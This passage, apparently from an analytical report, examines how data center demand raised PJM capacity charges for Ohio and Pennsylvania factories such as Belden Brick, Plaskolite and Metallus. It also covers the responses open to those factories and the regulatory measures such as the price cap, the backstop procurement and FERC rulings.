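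Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, for an average cost of $100 per megawatt-hour. If new customers increase sales by 10 percent but add only $50 million to its costs, the average falls to about $95.

Data centers in PJM spread fixed costs in the same way, but the saving is small compared with their effect on capacity charges. PJM's 2025/26 forecast included 7,927 megawatts of data center demand. If data centers drew all of that around the clock, they made up about 8.5 percent of average demand in the first half of 2026. If they also required no new transmission lines, other customers would have paid about $21.70 per megawatt-hour for transmission without them, instead of $19.88. Data centers would then have saved those customers a little under $2 per megawatt-hour on transmission while adding $11.11 through capacity charges. They might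 also reduce what others pay for local distribution, but very large users often connect directly to the high-voltage grid and contribute little to distribution costs.

The difference comes from how customers pay for capacity. When a regulated utility builds a plant to serve new demand, it averages the cost with that of its existing plants and charges customers the average. In PJM's auction, new demand can raise the price of all capacity, including that of old plants. A capacity surplus kept PJM's price low until 2024/25, so a study of earlier years would not show the effect.

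Demand was also growing more slowly then. US electricity demand grew 1.1 percent a year from 2019 to 2025 but 2.1 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley figures in EUCI's *Electric prices jump 9% year over year*. Slower growth gives developers more time to add supply before the surplus runs out.

Knakmuhs, writing for the Chamber of Commerce, argues that data centers are not what makes power expensive, because Virginia, Texas and North Carolina have many of them and prices below the national average. This is a fair objection to the idea that data centers always raise local power prices, but it is much weaker as an account of PJM. Most of Texas has no capacity market, and most of North Carolina is outside PJM. Virginia's price was low in 2025, but by February 2026 it was 26.3 percent higher than a year earlier, a larger increase than in Ohio or Pennsylvania.

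Comparing states also misses costs that cross state lines. A data center in Virginia can raise the capacity price as much for a factory in Ohio as for one in Virginia. Comparing the two states can then make it seem that the data center didn't raise prices.

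## What did individual factories pay, and how did they respond?

Belden Brick and Plaskolite gave Reuters figures for their capacity charges, which rose to 7.5 times their earlier level at Belden and 6 times at Plaskolite. Both sets of figures fit the billing formula. Belden has raised its prices, but most of the responses are still plans, with other companies considering on-site power or night work. Reuters named no factory that had closed or moved because of its electricity costs.

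### Belden Brick

Electricity costs at Belden Brick, a 141-year-old family company, rose 90 percent in 2025 after being fairly stable for years, according to Inside Retail. Its monthly capacity charge rose from $1,600 to $12,000. The company raised brick prices by 4 percent, but its profits still shrank. Brad Belden, its president, warned that some local manufacturers were "on the razor's edge."

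Some outlets got the figures wrong. Ars Technica's *Data centers' energy demand threatens Trump's "Made in America" plan* (2026) gives $1,600 and $12,000 as Belden's whole monthly electricity bill, which implies that its power costs rose 650 percent rather than 90 percent.

The billing formula gives the peak demand implied by each charge. The table uses a scaling factor of 1 and assumes that Belden started from the $29.50 price that applied in most of Ohio.

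| Monthly charge | If it dates from | Monthly cost of one megawatt | Implied peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,600 | 2024/25 | about $980 | 1.64 MW |
| $12,000 | 2025/26 | about $7,710 | 1.56 MW |
| $12,000 | 2026/27 | about $9,180 | 1.31 MW |

The two charges agree to within 5 percent if the $12,000 dates from 2025/26. A scaling factor of 1.05 for 2024/25 would make them match, and the actual factor was probably somewhat above 1. If Belden's peak has stayed the same, its charge would have risen again in June 2026, to about $14,300.

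The 90 percent figure is harder to reconcile with the capacity charge, which added $10,400 a month. If that was the whole increase, Belden was paying only about $11,600 a month for electricity before. At Ohio's average industrial price for 2024, that would buy about 163 megawatt-hours, enough to run at 1.6 megawatts for about 100 hours. Even if capacity was only half the increase, the earlier bill would have covered about 200 hours a month, not much more than one weekday shift. Brick plants usually keep their kilns hot day and night, though they may use much less power outside the day shift.

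The $12,000 may be for one plant or one meter, while the 90 percent covers the whole company. Or Belden's energy costs may also have risen a lot, in which case the article overstates how much capacity charges contributed.

Belden's extra capacity cost comes to about $125,000 a year, which a 4 percent price increase would cover on sales of just $3.1 million. Belden probably sells far more than that, so something else, such as other costs or weaker sales, must also have hurt its profits, unless its full capacity charge is much larger than $12,000.

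### Plaskolite and Tosoh SMD

Plaskolite, a plastics manufacturer based in Columbus, paid $1.2 million a year for capacity at its Pennsylvania and Ohio plants, up from $200,000 the year before. The jump probably came from the June 2025 price increase, because the June 2026 increase added only about 19 percent to capacity charges for a customer with an unchanged peak.

At 2025/26 prices, Plaskolite's $1.2 million annual charge paid for about 13 megawatts of peak demand. The $200,000 it paid a year earlier would have covered about 17 megawatts in most of Ohio but only 10 in PPL's part of Pennsylvania, where the price was higher. Both charges are consistent with a total peak of 13 megawatts split between the two states. With the same peak, Plaskolite's charge would have reached about $1.4 million a year in June 2026.

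Timothy Ling, Plaskolite's senior environmental director, told Reuters that the company was considering replacing grid power with a direct natural gas feed. It is unclear whether Plaskolite would generate its own electricity or switch some equipment to gas.

Tosoh SMD, an electronics materials maker in Grove City, Ohio, is considering more production on the overnight shift, when electricity is cheaper but workers are harder to find. The article gives no figures for the company's power bill.

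All three companies belong to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, according to its *Reuters Shows the Real Cost of Getting Forecasts Wrong* (2026). Brad Belden chairs the association's energy committee and sits on its board. In a February 2026 newspaper opinion piece, he blamed speculative demand forecasts and utilities' guaranteed returns for rising bills. The association's *Manufacturers Plan with Discipline, Utilities Should Too* (2026) summarizes the piece. Ling has testified in the Ohio Senate for changes to state electricity law, according to the Scioto Post's *Ohio Manufacturers Testify on Key Energy Legislation, Urge Changes for Cost Savings*.

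The best-known cases come from companies that were already campaigning on electricity costs. That doesn't make their figures wrong, and the capacity charges are consistent with public prices.

### Steel mills and foundries

Metallus, a steelmaker in Canton, Ohio, with about 1,900 employees, has reported a much larger dollar increase. Its president, Kris Westbrooks, told the Congressional Steel Caucus in June that the company's electricity generation costs had risen by about 70 percent since 2024, adding nearly $15 million a year (Westbrooks 2026, *Testimony of Kris Westbrooks*). His figures imply that annual generation costs rose from about $21 million to about $36 million.

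He didn't separate capacity from energy, but a hypothetical mill can show roughly how the increase might divide. A mill in most parts of Ohio that draws a steady 70 megawatts and pays PJM's average energy price would have paid about $10 million more for energy in 2025 than in 2024. Its annual capacity charge would have risen by about $5.7 million between 2024/25 and 2025/26. Its total for energy and capacity would have gone from about $20 million to $36 million, close to what Metallus reported, with capacity making up a little over a third of the increase. Metallus's split may be different, since it could have a fixed energy price or reduce its use at the peaks.

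Steel mills that melt scrap in electric arc furnaces typically need 40 to 200 megawatts each, according to a Steel Manufacturers Association statement to Congress reported in SteelOrbis' *US steel industry stresses need for affordable, reliable electricity* (2026). A mill that drew that much in all five peak hours would owe $4.4 million to $22 million for capacity in 2026/27. Two years earlier, the charge in most of Ohio would have been about $0.5 million to $2.3 million.

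The association has warned that steel companies in the PJM region are paying tens of millions of dollars a year more for power. That figure is plausible for a single company with one very large mill or several smaller ones, but it is probably too low as an industry total, since Metallus alone reports nearly $15 million.

Foundries can be just as large. CUNY's business journalism program reported that Charlotte Pipe and Foundry in North Carolina uses 72 megawatts at its iron foundry. At PJM's 2026/27 price, a foundry with a 72-megawatt share of the peak would owe about $7.9 million a year. But most of North Carolina is outside PJM, and Brad Muller, the company's government affairs manager, discussed future costs and rules, not a capacity bill the company had already received.

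### Cutting use in the peak hours

A factory that used one megawatt less in the five coincident peak hours of summer 2026 will save about $113,000, but not until the delivery year that begins in June 2027.

The factory has to guess in advance which days will count. If it cuts its use by one megawatt for three hours on each of 15 hot days and catches all five peaks, it gives up 45 megawatt-hours and saves about $2,500 for each one. Ohio's average industrial price in 2025 was about $85 per megawatt-hour.

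At that rate, stopping can be profitable even for a steel mill. An arc furnace needs roughly half a megawatt-hour to melt a ton of scrap, so one megawatt-hour produces about two tons of steel, worth around $2,400 at August 2026 prices. Stopping would save the mill slightly more than that per megawatt-hour, and the mill would keep the scrap. If it can melt the scrap later that evening, it loses very little.

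Arc furnaces are well suited to this because they work in batches, and a mill can delay the next one. A glass furnace, by contrast, has to stay hot for years, because if it cooled, the glass would harden and the lining could crack. A foundry can hold molten iron at lower power for a while but can't turn its furnaces off. Most brick kilns burn gas, but they need electric fans to keep the heat even, and a sudden change in temperature can ruin the bricks inside. A brick plant may still be able to stop grinding and shaping clay for an afternoon if it has enough unfired bricks to keep the kiln full.

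The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Energy* (2026) page says that an unexpected power outage lasting seconds can cause hours of lost production. A planned reduction should disrupt production less, but the risk of disruption helps explain why many plants can offer to cut only part of their demand.

Other customers pay for most of the saving. PJM's *Questions on 5CPs and Peak Shaving*, written around 2016, explains that reducing demand on the peak days usually lowers a customer's share but does little to lower the forecast for its zone. PJM based that forecast on the daily peaks of every summer day over 18 years, so cutting demand on a few days barely affected it.

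Suppose a zone has 100 factories that each use 10 megawatts in the peak hours, and a total capacity bill of $110 million. If one factory halves its use in those hours, its charge falls from $1.1 million to about $553,000, and each of the other 99 pays about $5,500 more. If all 100 halved their use, each would still owe $1.1 million. The total would fall only if they kept their peak use down for enough years to lower the demand forecast.

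Reducing electricity use at the peak can therefore make sense for one factory without doing much for manufacturers as a group. It also favors plants that can stop production easily over those that can't.

### Being paid for demand response

Factories can also earn money from demand response, usually through a company that manages many customers and keeps part of the payment. That income rises with the capacity price.

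PJM bought all 7,017 megawatts of demand response that customers offered for 2028/29. At $325 per megawatt-day, that capacity is worth about $832 million for the year, which factories will share with stores, offices and other customers. American Electric Power's zone, which includes much of Ohio, supplied the most, with 1,220 megawatts. FirstEnergy's Ohio zone supplied 663 megawatts.

For 2026/27, PJM credited demand response at about 69 percent of its nominal size, so one megawatt earned about $83,000 before the company managing the demand response took its share. A factory that peaks at 10 megawatts and can cut three could recover nearly a quarter of its $1.1 million capacity charge. For 2028/29, the credit is about 91 percent, which raises the value of one megawatt to about $108,000.

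A factory can't use the same reduction both to meet a demand response commitment and to lower its capacity charge. When customers cut their use because PJM called on them, PJM adds the estimated reduction back before utilities calculate their peak shares. If the evening of 2 July is one of summer 2026's five peaks, factories that cut back to meet a demand response commitment should be charged as if they had kept running, while a factory that stopped voluntarily would get a lower share. A factory that routinely avoids the peaks also has less demand reduction left to sell.

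Demand response has not grown despite the high capacity price. Offers before derating fell from 8,010 megawatts for 2025/26 to 7,714 for 2028/29, according to PJM. Most customers who could cut their power use cheaply were probably already taking part. Others may not want to commit to cutting it whenever PJM calls, and the calls may become more frequent as reserves shrink.

Requests to cut power use may also come outside summer. In October 2026 PJM issued alerts during unusually warm weather, when many power plants were out of service for planned maintenance. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association told members that factories in the demand response program might have had to cut back that week.

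Data center companies are starting to pay other electricity customers to ease the load on the grid when it is strained. In October, Google agreed to fund another 1,070 megawatts of this relief across the PJM region, after 100 megawatts announced in June. Voltus, an energy technology company, will pay homes, businesses and industrial sites to use less power or to run batteries and generators. Voltus expects to take three to four years to assemble the full amount, so the deal will do little to lower factories' 2026 bills.

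### Generating power on site

Belden is also thinking about generating its own power, which would let it avoid the peaks without interrupting production.

The capacity saving alone is unlikely to pay for a new generator. Recent and proposed large gas plants in the region range from $1,100 to $3,000 per kilowatt, or $1.1 million to $3 million per megawatt. At those prices, a one-megawatt generator that saved $110,000 a year in capacity charges would take 10 to 27 years to pay for itself, before fuel and maintenance. Small generators may cost more or less, but the factory would probably need to save on energy and delivery too. The investment is easier to justify if the factory can also use the generator's waste heat.

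The savings from on-site generation also depend on reliability. If a one-megawatt generator breaks down during one of the five peaks, the factory's share goes up by about 0.2 megawatts, which costs about $22,000 over the following delivery year. A factory that leaves the grid entirely avoids the capacity charge but needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance. Many existing backup generators can't be used to reduce capacity charges because their permits allow them to run only in emergencies. A federal proposal to charge for transmission on self-generated power could also reduce the savings.

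Cleveland-Cliffs is preparing to build a cogeneration plant, which produces both electricity and useful heat, at its Middletown steelworks in Ohio, according to a statement to the steel caucus (Bloom, 2026). The plant is part of a larger investment that includes rebuilding a blast furnace, so the company may have wanted it even if capacity prices had stayed low.

### Moving work to the night

Moving production to the night can lower both energy and capacity costs. Energy is usually cheaper at night, though it wasn't in January and February 2026. Night production lowers capacity costs by avoiding the summer peaks, which tend to fall in the late afternoon or early evening. A factory that moved one megawatt of work to the night only from June to September could therefore save as much on capacity as one that moved it all year.

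Adding a night shift without cutting daytime production would not lower Tosoh's capacity charge, although the company could spread the charge over more output.

Extra pay for night work can easily use up the saving. Suppose moving one megawatt of work requires 20 people on nights for four months, each working about 700 hours. A premium of $3 an hour would cost $42,000, well below the $110,000 saving. For 60 people, it would cost $126,000. Night work therefore suits plants that use a lot of power and few workers, and many of those already run around the clock.

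A cheaper option for smaller companies is to check their bills for errors. SM Engineering, which audits utility bills, told CUNY that it used to work mostly for large manufacturers but was getting more requests from small and medium-sized ones.

### Can factories absorb the cost?

How easily a factory can absorb the increase depends on electricity's share of its total cost, its profit margin, and whether it can raise prices. Suppose a factory earns a profit of 5 percent of sales and its power price rises by a fifth, roughly as much as the average industrial price in Ohio and Pennsylvania rose in 2025. The increase takes about an eighth of the profit if electricity costs 3 percent of sales, and two-fifths if it costs 10 percent.

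Ars Technica puts electricity at 20 to 40 percent of the cost of making steel, which is hard to reconcile with S&P Global's *Higher costs, contract mix limit Cleveland-Cliffs' gains from US steel tariffs* (2026). In it, the analyst Samuel McKinney says raw materials make up about 75 percent of production costs for arc furnace mills, which leaves about 25 percent for electricity, wages, maintenance and everything else. The 20 to 40 percent may be a share of costs other than raw materials, in which case electricity would be 5 to 10 percent of the total.

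The share looks even lower for Metallus. It had sales of $1.2 billion in 2025, according to Recycling Today, and roughly broke even, so its costs were about equal to its sales. The $36 million implied by Westbrooks's testimony is about 3 percent of that. Delivery charges would raise the share, but probably not to anywhere near 20 percent.

The extra $15 million is only about 1.25 percent of Metallus's sales, but it is large relative to the company's earnings, which were a profit of $1.3 million in 2024 and a loss of $1.2 million in 2025. Metallus attributed its fourth-quarter 2025 loss to seasonally lower shipments and to manufacturing costs tied partly to maintenance.

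Many steelmakers can afford the increase for now because steel prices have risen much more per ton than power costs. Hot-rolled steel sold for $1,205 a ton in August 2026, about $385 more than a year earlier, after the United States imposed a 50 percent tariff on imports. The rise in Ohio's average industrial power price from 2024 to 2025 added about $7 to the cost of melting a ton. S&P Global reported that Nucor and Steel Dynamics both shipped record amounts in the second quarter of 2026. Nucor's chief executive told the steel caucus in his *Opening Statement* that the industry was performing well (Topalian, 2026). However, both companies sell nationally, and a mill with older fixed-price contracts would have gained less from the higher prices.

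A factory in Ohio can raise its prices more easily if its competitors' power costs have risen as much as its own. If those competitors are outside PJM, it may lose orders. Belden's bricks are heavy and expensive to ship, so distant competitors have a harder time undercutting it than they would a maker of plastic sheets or electronic materials.

Some manufacturers also benefit from data centers because developers buy steel, construction equipment, cooling systems and electrical products, according to CUNY. A steel mill may recover some of its higher power costs through those sales, but a company whose products data centers don't need can't.

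### Closures and relocation

| Company | What it has done | What it is considering |
|---|---|---|
| Belden Brick | Raised prices by 4 percent and looked for cost cuts | On-site generation |
| Plaskolite | No change reported | A direct natural gas feed |
| Tosoh SMD | No change reported | More night production |
| Metallus | Continued to invest in its plants | No change reported |

Paul Cicio, president of the Industrial Energy Consumers of America, told Reuters that higher power costs could affect whether some plants can keep operating. Reuters also reported that some businesses were considering relocating, but didn't name them. Westbrooks called the increase unsustainable, yet Metallus spent about $110 million on new assets in 2025 and planned to spend about $70 million more in 2026. The US Army is helping to pay for some of Metallus's new equipment, which will make steel for artillery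 shells.

A factory cannot lower its capacity price by moving within PJM, because the price is now the same in every zone. It would have to leave the region or find a utility that arranges its own capacity more cheaply. For a plant with a 10-megawatt peak in most of Ohio, the annual capacity charge is about $1 million higher than in 2024/25. That increase alone is unlikely to justify abandoning a working factory and training a new workforce elsewhere, but it could be enough to shut a plant that was already close to closing.

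New investment is easier to move than an existing plant. A company with plants in several states can keep its Ohio factory open and put its next production line elsewhere, which would not show up as a closure. Price may not be the only reason to expand elsewhere. In a December survey of food and beverage manufacturers cited by CUNY, 52 percent of those looking to expand said their utilities didn't have enough capacity to serve them.

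## What is being done to hold the charge down or make data centers pay it?

The price cap has held down factories' capacity charges since June 2026. Plans to shift the cost to data centers have not yet changed factories' bills. FERC has suspended one plan and rejected most of another, and a White House pledge does not change PJM's rules. PJM has already set capacity prices through May 2029, so the first price any plan could still lower is for 2029/30.

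| Measure | Where it stood in early December 2026 | Earliest effect on a factory's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Price cap | In force for four auctions, through 2029/30 | June 2026 |
| Backstop purchase of new capacity | FERC suspended it; PJM wants to take bids in March 2027 | June 2028 |
| New data centers bring their own capacity or lose power first | FERC rejected it in October | Would have lowered prices from June 2029 |
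| Separate auction for data centers | A proposal from the market monitor | June 2029 |
| Ratepayer protection pledge | A promise, with no change to PJM's rules | None on its own |
| FERC's June 2026 large load orders | PJM has to add new transmission services and defend or change its rules | Probably June 2029 for capacity |
| Delay of the 2029/30 auction | Consumer advocates and the monitor asked for it in November | June 2029 |

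### The price cap

In December 2024, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro complained to FERC that PJM's demand curve allowed prices far above what customers should have to pay, when developers couldn't build fast enough to respond. A month later, he and PJM agreed on a price cap of about $325 per megawatt-day and a floor of about $175. FERC approved both for the 2026/27 and 2027/28 auctions, and in April 2026 it extended them to the next two auctions, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). FERC accepted the extension as a temporary way to steady prices while PJM works on larger reforms.

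The cap has saved factories more with each auction. When PJM announced the 2026/27 price, it estimated that the price would have been $388.57 without the cap. At that price, the hypothetical factory with a 10-megawatt peak would be paying about $199,000 more this year. For 2028/29, PJM's simulation without the cap gives a price of $554.72 in most of the region and a total $13.3 billion higher. The same factory would have paid about $785,000 on top of its charge of about $1.1 million for the year.

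Critics object that a cap weakens the incentive to build just when the region is short of capacity. One megawatt of accredited capacity earns about $119,000 a year at the capped price of $325 per megawatt-day and would earn about $202,000 at the uncapped price of $554.72. Suppose a new gas plant costs $3 million per megawatt and its investors need 10 percent of that, or $300,000, each year. Ignoring derating, the plant would have to make about $180,000 per megawatt from energy sales with the cap, but only about $100,000 without it.

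The usual reply is that turbines are so scarce that a higher price for 2028/29 could not have gotten a new gas plant built by 2028. Customers would have paid the extra $13.3 billion mostly to existing plants. PJM argued that the capped price still gives those plants a reason to stay open. That seems right, because the capped price is more than twice what the market monitor estimated the owner of a typical combined-cycle plant could save by closing.

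That reply gets weaker each time FERC extends the cap, because an investor deciding today cares about prices in the 2030s and, after two rounds of caps, has reason to expect a third. After the July auction, Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop," Howland reported in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026). She said the current system was failing to bring in either new capacity or more demand response.

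The Buckeye Institute, which supports Ohio's forecast bill, argues that the cap shields states that block new supply from the cost of doing so. The argument has some merit, since customers in those states would otherwise pay more and might press for a change in policy. But the uncapped price would have been the same in most of the region, so Ohio factories would have paid it too.

In a concurrence on the extension, FERC Commissioner David Rosner traced the compressed auction schedule to FERC's own order delaying PJM's auctions after a complaint filed in 2016. He wrote that PJM had been "in a constant state of triage" ever since.

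### Buying new capacity outside the auction

PJM's main plan for the shortfall is a one-time purchase of new capacity called the Reliability Backstop Procurement. In January 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked for an emergency auction. PJM filed its proposal with FERC on 31 July, according to the American Public Power Association.

The purchase would cover only new capacity, including new demand response, that can be available by June 2032. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) describes contracts that run for up to 15 years and end in May 2043. Sellers would name their own prices, and PJM would choose the projects that could start earliest, then the cheapest among those. The average price could not exceed $555 per megawatt-day.

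Each contract would top up what the plant earns in PJM's regular auctions. If a developer wins a contract at $500 and the regular price is $325, customers pay the extra $175. If the regular price later rises to $550, the owner gives back $50. This makes the plant's capacity income predictable, which it is not under the regular one-year price. An owner whose plant opens late would owe 20 percent of the contract price until it opens, and would lose the contract after three years. The owner would not owe the 20 percent for delays caused solely by grid upgrades.

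The $555 limit is almost exactly what the 2028/29 auction price would have been without the cap. PJM would therefore offer new plants roughly the uncapped market price without paying it to every old plant. If PJM bought the full 6,831-megawatt shortfall at $555 and the regular price stayed at $325, the extra cost would be about $573 million a year. Lifting the cap would have cost $13.3 billion for 2028/29 alone.

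### Who would pay for the backstop

PJM's July plan would have divided the cost among areas according to the growth in large loads expected in each between the summers of 2026 and 2028. Those shares would have stayed fixed for 15 years. Each utility would then have assigned its area's share to particular customers, and PJM intended the new data centers to pay.

But PJM can't make a utility do that. If a utility didn't assign the cost to anyone, PJM would charge everyone in the area, including factories, according to peak load contribution. PJM acknowledged that it was unclear which customers would pay in states that had no framework for charging new data centers. PJM said in its filing that the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026).

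If the $573 million were spread evenly across all customers, the 10-megawatt factory would pay about $37,000 a year more for capacity, an increase of 3 percent. A factory in an area with many new data centers could pay considerably more. Because the shares were fixed, customers there could have kept paying for a data center that never opened.

The July plan required suppliers to post $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt of backstop capacity assigned to them. That is more than the extra charges for one megawatt over the full 15 years, which come to about $1.26 million at the $555 limit and a regular price of $325. Suppliers would probably have passed some of the cost of the collateral on to customers.

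On 29 September FERC accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, FERC opened proceedings on the division of costs, the collateral, and what a utility would owe if it left PJM. It also encouraged PJM to file a revised plan instead of waiting for those proceedings to finish. PJM had planned to start taking offers on 30 September and had to postpone, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess," as Howland reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026).

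PJM filed the revised plan on 29 October. The plan would allocate the cost based on the growth in large loads from the actual summer 2026 peak to the 2028/29 forecast, counting only firm growth that utilities report. It would also lower the collateral. PJM would take bids from 1 to 28 March 2027 and publish the results on 10 May, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). FERC normally has 60 days to act on such a filing, so its decision would be due at the end of December.

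The revised formula should send more of the cost to the areas where data centers are growing, but within each area the utility and its state still have to make sure the data centers pay it.

### A much smaller purchase

Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimate that PJM may buy as little as 630 megawatts because utilities have since lowered their large load forecasts, Howland reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). PJM will also subtract from its purchase any new capacity that data centers contract for privately, and it has been running a matchmaking process for such deals since June.

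A drop from about 6,800 megawatts to 630 would equal about 40 percent of the new data center demand in the 2028/29 forecast. It would support critics who think the forecasts are inflated, although a stricter definition of firm demand could explain part of the drop.

At 630 megawatts, the 10-megawatt factory would pay at most about $3,400 a year if everyone shared the cost equally. The charge could begin in June 2028 but would more likely start later, because customers pay only for capacity that a plant has delivered. Few projects chosen in May 2027 will be ready a year later, apart from demand response and perhaps some batteries.

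The purchase could also lower the regular price, since owners would have to offer their contracted capacity in PJM's auctions at $0. But the cap limits this benefit. Closing the whole 2028/29 shortfall would have cut the uncapped price by about $115 but left the actual price at the cap. If the cap expires after 2029/30, adding a similar amount of capacity could save the 10-megawatt factory nearly $400,000 a year, though adding 630 megawatts would save it much less.

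A factory could in principle sell demand response to the backstop at its own asking price. But the company managing the demand response would need contracts with specific sites for the full term, and few manufacturers know how much power they will be able to give up in 2043.

### Bring your own capacity, or lose power first

In August 2026 PJM proposed a second plan, for new loads of 50 megawatts or more. Customers with such loads could buy their own new capacity or arrange to use their own backup power in emergencies. From June 2027, PJM could cut off customers that had done neither whenever the grid was under stress. Chilsen explains on the blog of the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, that these cuts would come before other pre-emergency measures. Factories in demand response programs would therefore probably be asked to cut their power use less often.

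The more important change for bills was that PJM would leave these data centers out of the demand curve. If PJM is going to cut a data center's power during a shortage, it doesn't need to buy capacity for it, and other customers shouldn't pay a higher price because of it. PJM's board had at first wanted to keep these data centers in the curve.

The market monitor's figures for 2028/29 give a rough idea of how much this could save. Without any data centers, the auction total falls from $16.4 billion to $10.1 billion. Data centers make up about 13 percent of the forecast peak, so other customers' share of the original total is about $14.3 billion. Paying $10.1 billion instead would cut their costs by about 29 percent, or roughly $325,000 a year for the 10-megawatt factory. PJM's plan would have saved less, because it left existing data centers in the auction.

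The savings could not have begun before June 2029, since PJM had already run the auctions for earlier years. Before then, the plan might have added a cost, because data centers could have claimed payment for the power cuts PJM imposed. States would have decided which customers paid.

FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such customers, but found that the rest appeared to be outside its jurisdiction or might unduly discriminate between customers, according to Troutman Energy Report. Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026) that the plan for cutting off data centers intruded on the states' authority.

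Both objections are hard to avoid. States regulate retail service, and deciding which retail customers lose power first comes close to regulating it. The discrimination objection arises because a data center that opens in 2028 strains the grid no more than an identical one next door that opened in 2024, yet only the newer one would have faced the cuts. PJM can answer that the newer one arrived when the region had no capacity to spare, but FERC found that argument insufficient, at least as PJM presented it.

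### The market monitor's separate auction

The market monitor would go further and take data centers out of the base auction. They would instead pay for new capacity themselves, through a separate auction with 15-year contracts.

The contracts resemble those in PJM's backstop, but under the backstop, data centers stay in the base auction and keep pushing up the price of capacity from old plants. A separate auction would end that effect and could save a factory up to the roughly $325,000 a year estimated above. The saving would be somewhat smaller if only new data centers had to use the separate auction. It could start with the 2029/30 delivery year only if PJM postponed the auction for that year and FERC approved new rules first.

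Under a separate auction, PJM would also have to decide what to do about data centers that open before their new plants do. It could make them wait, cut their power in emergencies, or serve them from everyone else's reserves. The monitor had asked FERC to rule that PJM may refuse large loads it can't serve reliably. FERC denied that complaint on 23 March 2026, finding that the monitor had not shown PJM would break any requirement without such authority, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). That denial and the October decision against cutting off data centers leave PJM with the third option, which moves the risk of a shortage onto other customers even if it lowers their bills.

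PJM's board has preferred the backstop, and FERC's concern about discrimination would probably apply to a separate auction as well.

### The White House pledge

Under President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, large electricity users are to pay for the power plants and grid equipment needed to serve them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) says these users should be able to build, bring or buy the capacity they need.

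The pledge does not change what PJM charges. PJM bills suppliers under a tariff that FERC has approved, and a company that broke the pledge would still owe only what the tariff and its utility's rates require. The department mentioned no penalty for breaking the pledge in its statement. It also urged PJM to change its rules to apply the same principle, which suggests that the pledge alone is not enough.

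The pledge may still have some influence. According to Chilsen, PJM argued that it obliges data centers to refuse payment for being cut off. A state regulator could also write similar terms into a utility's rates or a data center's contract, and those would be enforceable. Without such a step, a factory has no way to use the pledge to lower its bill.

### FERC's June 2026 orders

FERC issued two decisions in June 2026 on how large loads use PJM's grid. They deal mainly with transmission, but one could affect capacity prices.

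That decision concerns data centers and factories that connect directly to a power plant. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer them new kinds of transmission service, and in June it largely upheld that order, according to the National Law Review. One kind is available only when the grid has room and there is no emergency. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that a customer that chooses this service for all its grid power pays no capacity charge, because PJM doesn't have to plan for its demand.

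This is close to what PJM proposed in August, except that the customer chooses it and has a power plant next door. If data centers in the forecast chose this service, PJM could leave them out of its requirement. A factory next to a power plant could use the service too, but it would have to stop or run on that plant's power whenever PJM called an emergency.

The savings on capacity could come with higher transmission charges for some customers. Commissioner Judy Chang worried in a concurrence that customers who take little or no transmission service could leave others to pay more of the grid's cost, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

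In the other decision, on 18 June, FERC told PJM to justify its rules for large loads or propose new ones, but set no new charge for data centers. FERC (2026) cited "urgent challenges" in serving so many large loads while keeping power reliable and affordable. According to the law firm White & Case, PJM and the owners of its transmission lines had 30 days to report on whether there was enough generation for these customers and 60 days to respond on the rules.

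Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026) that consumer advocates from five states told FERC in July that the order also did not address who pays for grid upgrades. Transmission costs are a separate risk for factories from the capacity charge. They made up about the same share of wholesale costs as capacity in the first half of 2026, and no auction cap applies to them.

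### The auction for 2029/30

Ratepayer advocates and the market monitor want PJM to postpone its December 2026 auction. They argue that holding it then would threaten reliability and could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily, according to Howland. PJM had published no price for 2029/30 by 5 December, and it was still unclear whether the auction would take place that month.

The cap and floor apply to this auction. If the factory's obligation stays about the same as for 2028/29, its charge will be between roughly $600,000 and $1.1 million. If PJM holds the auction with a forecast like the last one, the price will probably be at or near the cap again. The case for waiting is stronger now that utilities have lowered their forecasts for 2028, because an auction based on outdated figures would commit factories to that price until May 2030.

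Waiting would also have a drawback, because it would give developers even less notice. Removing all data centers from the forecast would lower the price, but if PJM still had to serve them, it would leave everyone with smaller reserves. Screening out only the projects that are unlikely to open avoids that problem, so it is easier to defend.

Exelon, which owns PECO and several other utilities in the region, filed a complaint at FERC in November seeking a more lasting change, a "prompt" auction, Howland reported in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes* (2026). This auction would take place shortly before the delivery year, when PJM can see which data centers have opened. Factories would be less likely to pay for data centers that have not been built. However, developers would no longer get much warning of a shortage from the auction price, so PJM would need another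 way to get new power plants built, such as long-term contracts.

### Can anything lower the prices already set?

Capacity prices for 2026/27 through 2028/29 will almost certainly not come down. Plant owners took on obligations at those prices, and the law strongly discourages changing a rate afterward. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FERC could not let PJM change one of the inputs to the 2024/25 auction once bidding was over.

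Better demand forecasts will not lower the charge much. PJM is short of capacity for 2027/28 and 2028/29, so forecast demand would have to fall by thousands of megawatts before PJM had any surplus to sell back in the incremental auctions. Even then, PJM would pay the base auction price for most of the capacity it had bought.

The way customers divide the cost can still change. PJM spreads the capacity for a large new load across every supplier in the area unless the utility assigns it to one of them. The registry that FERC approved in October should make it easier for utilities to identify these loads and bill the right supplier. If a utility did so, a factory whose supplier passes on capacity costs could pay a lower charge before 2029, even with the auction price unchanged.

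## What do manufacturers' associations want, and do rules for data centers catch factories too?

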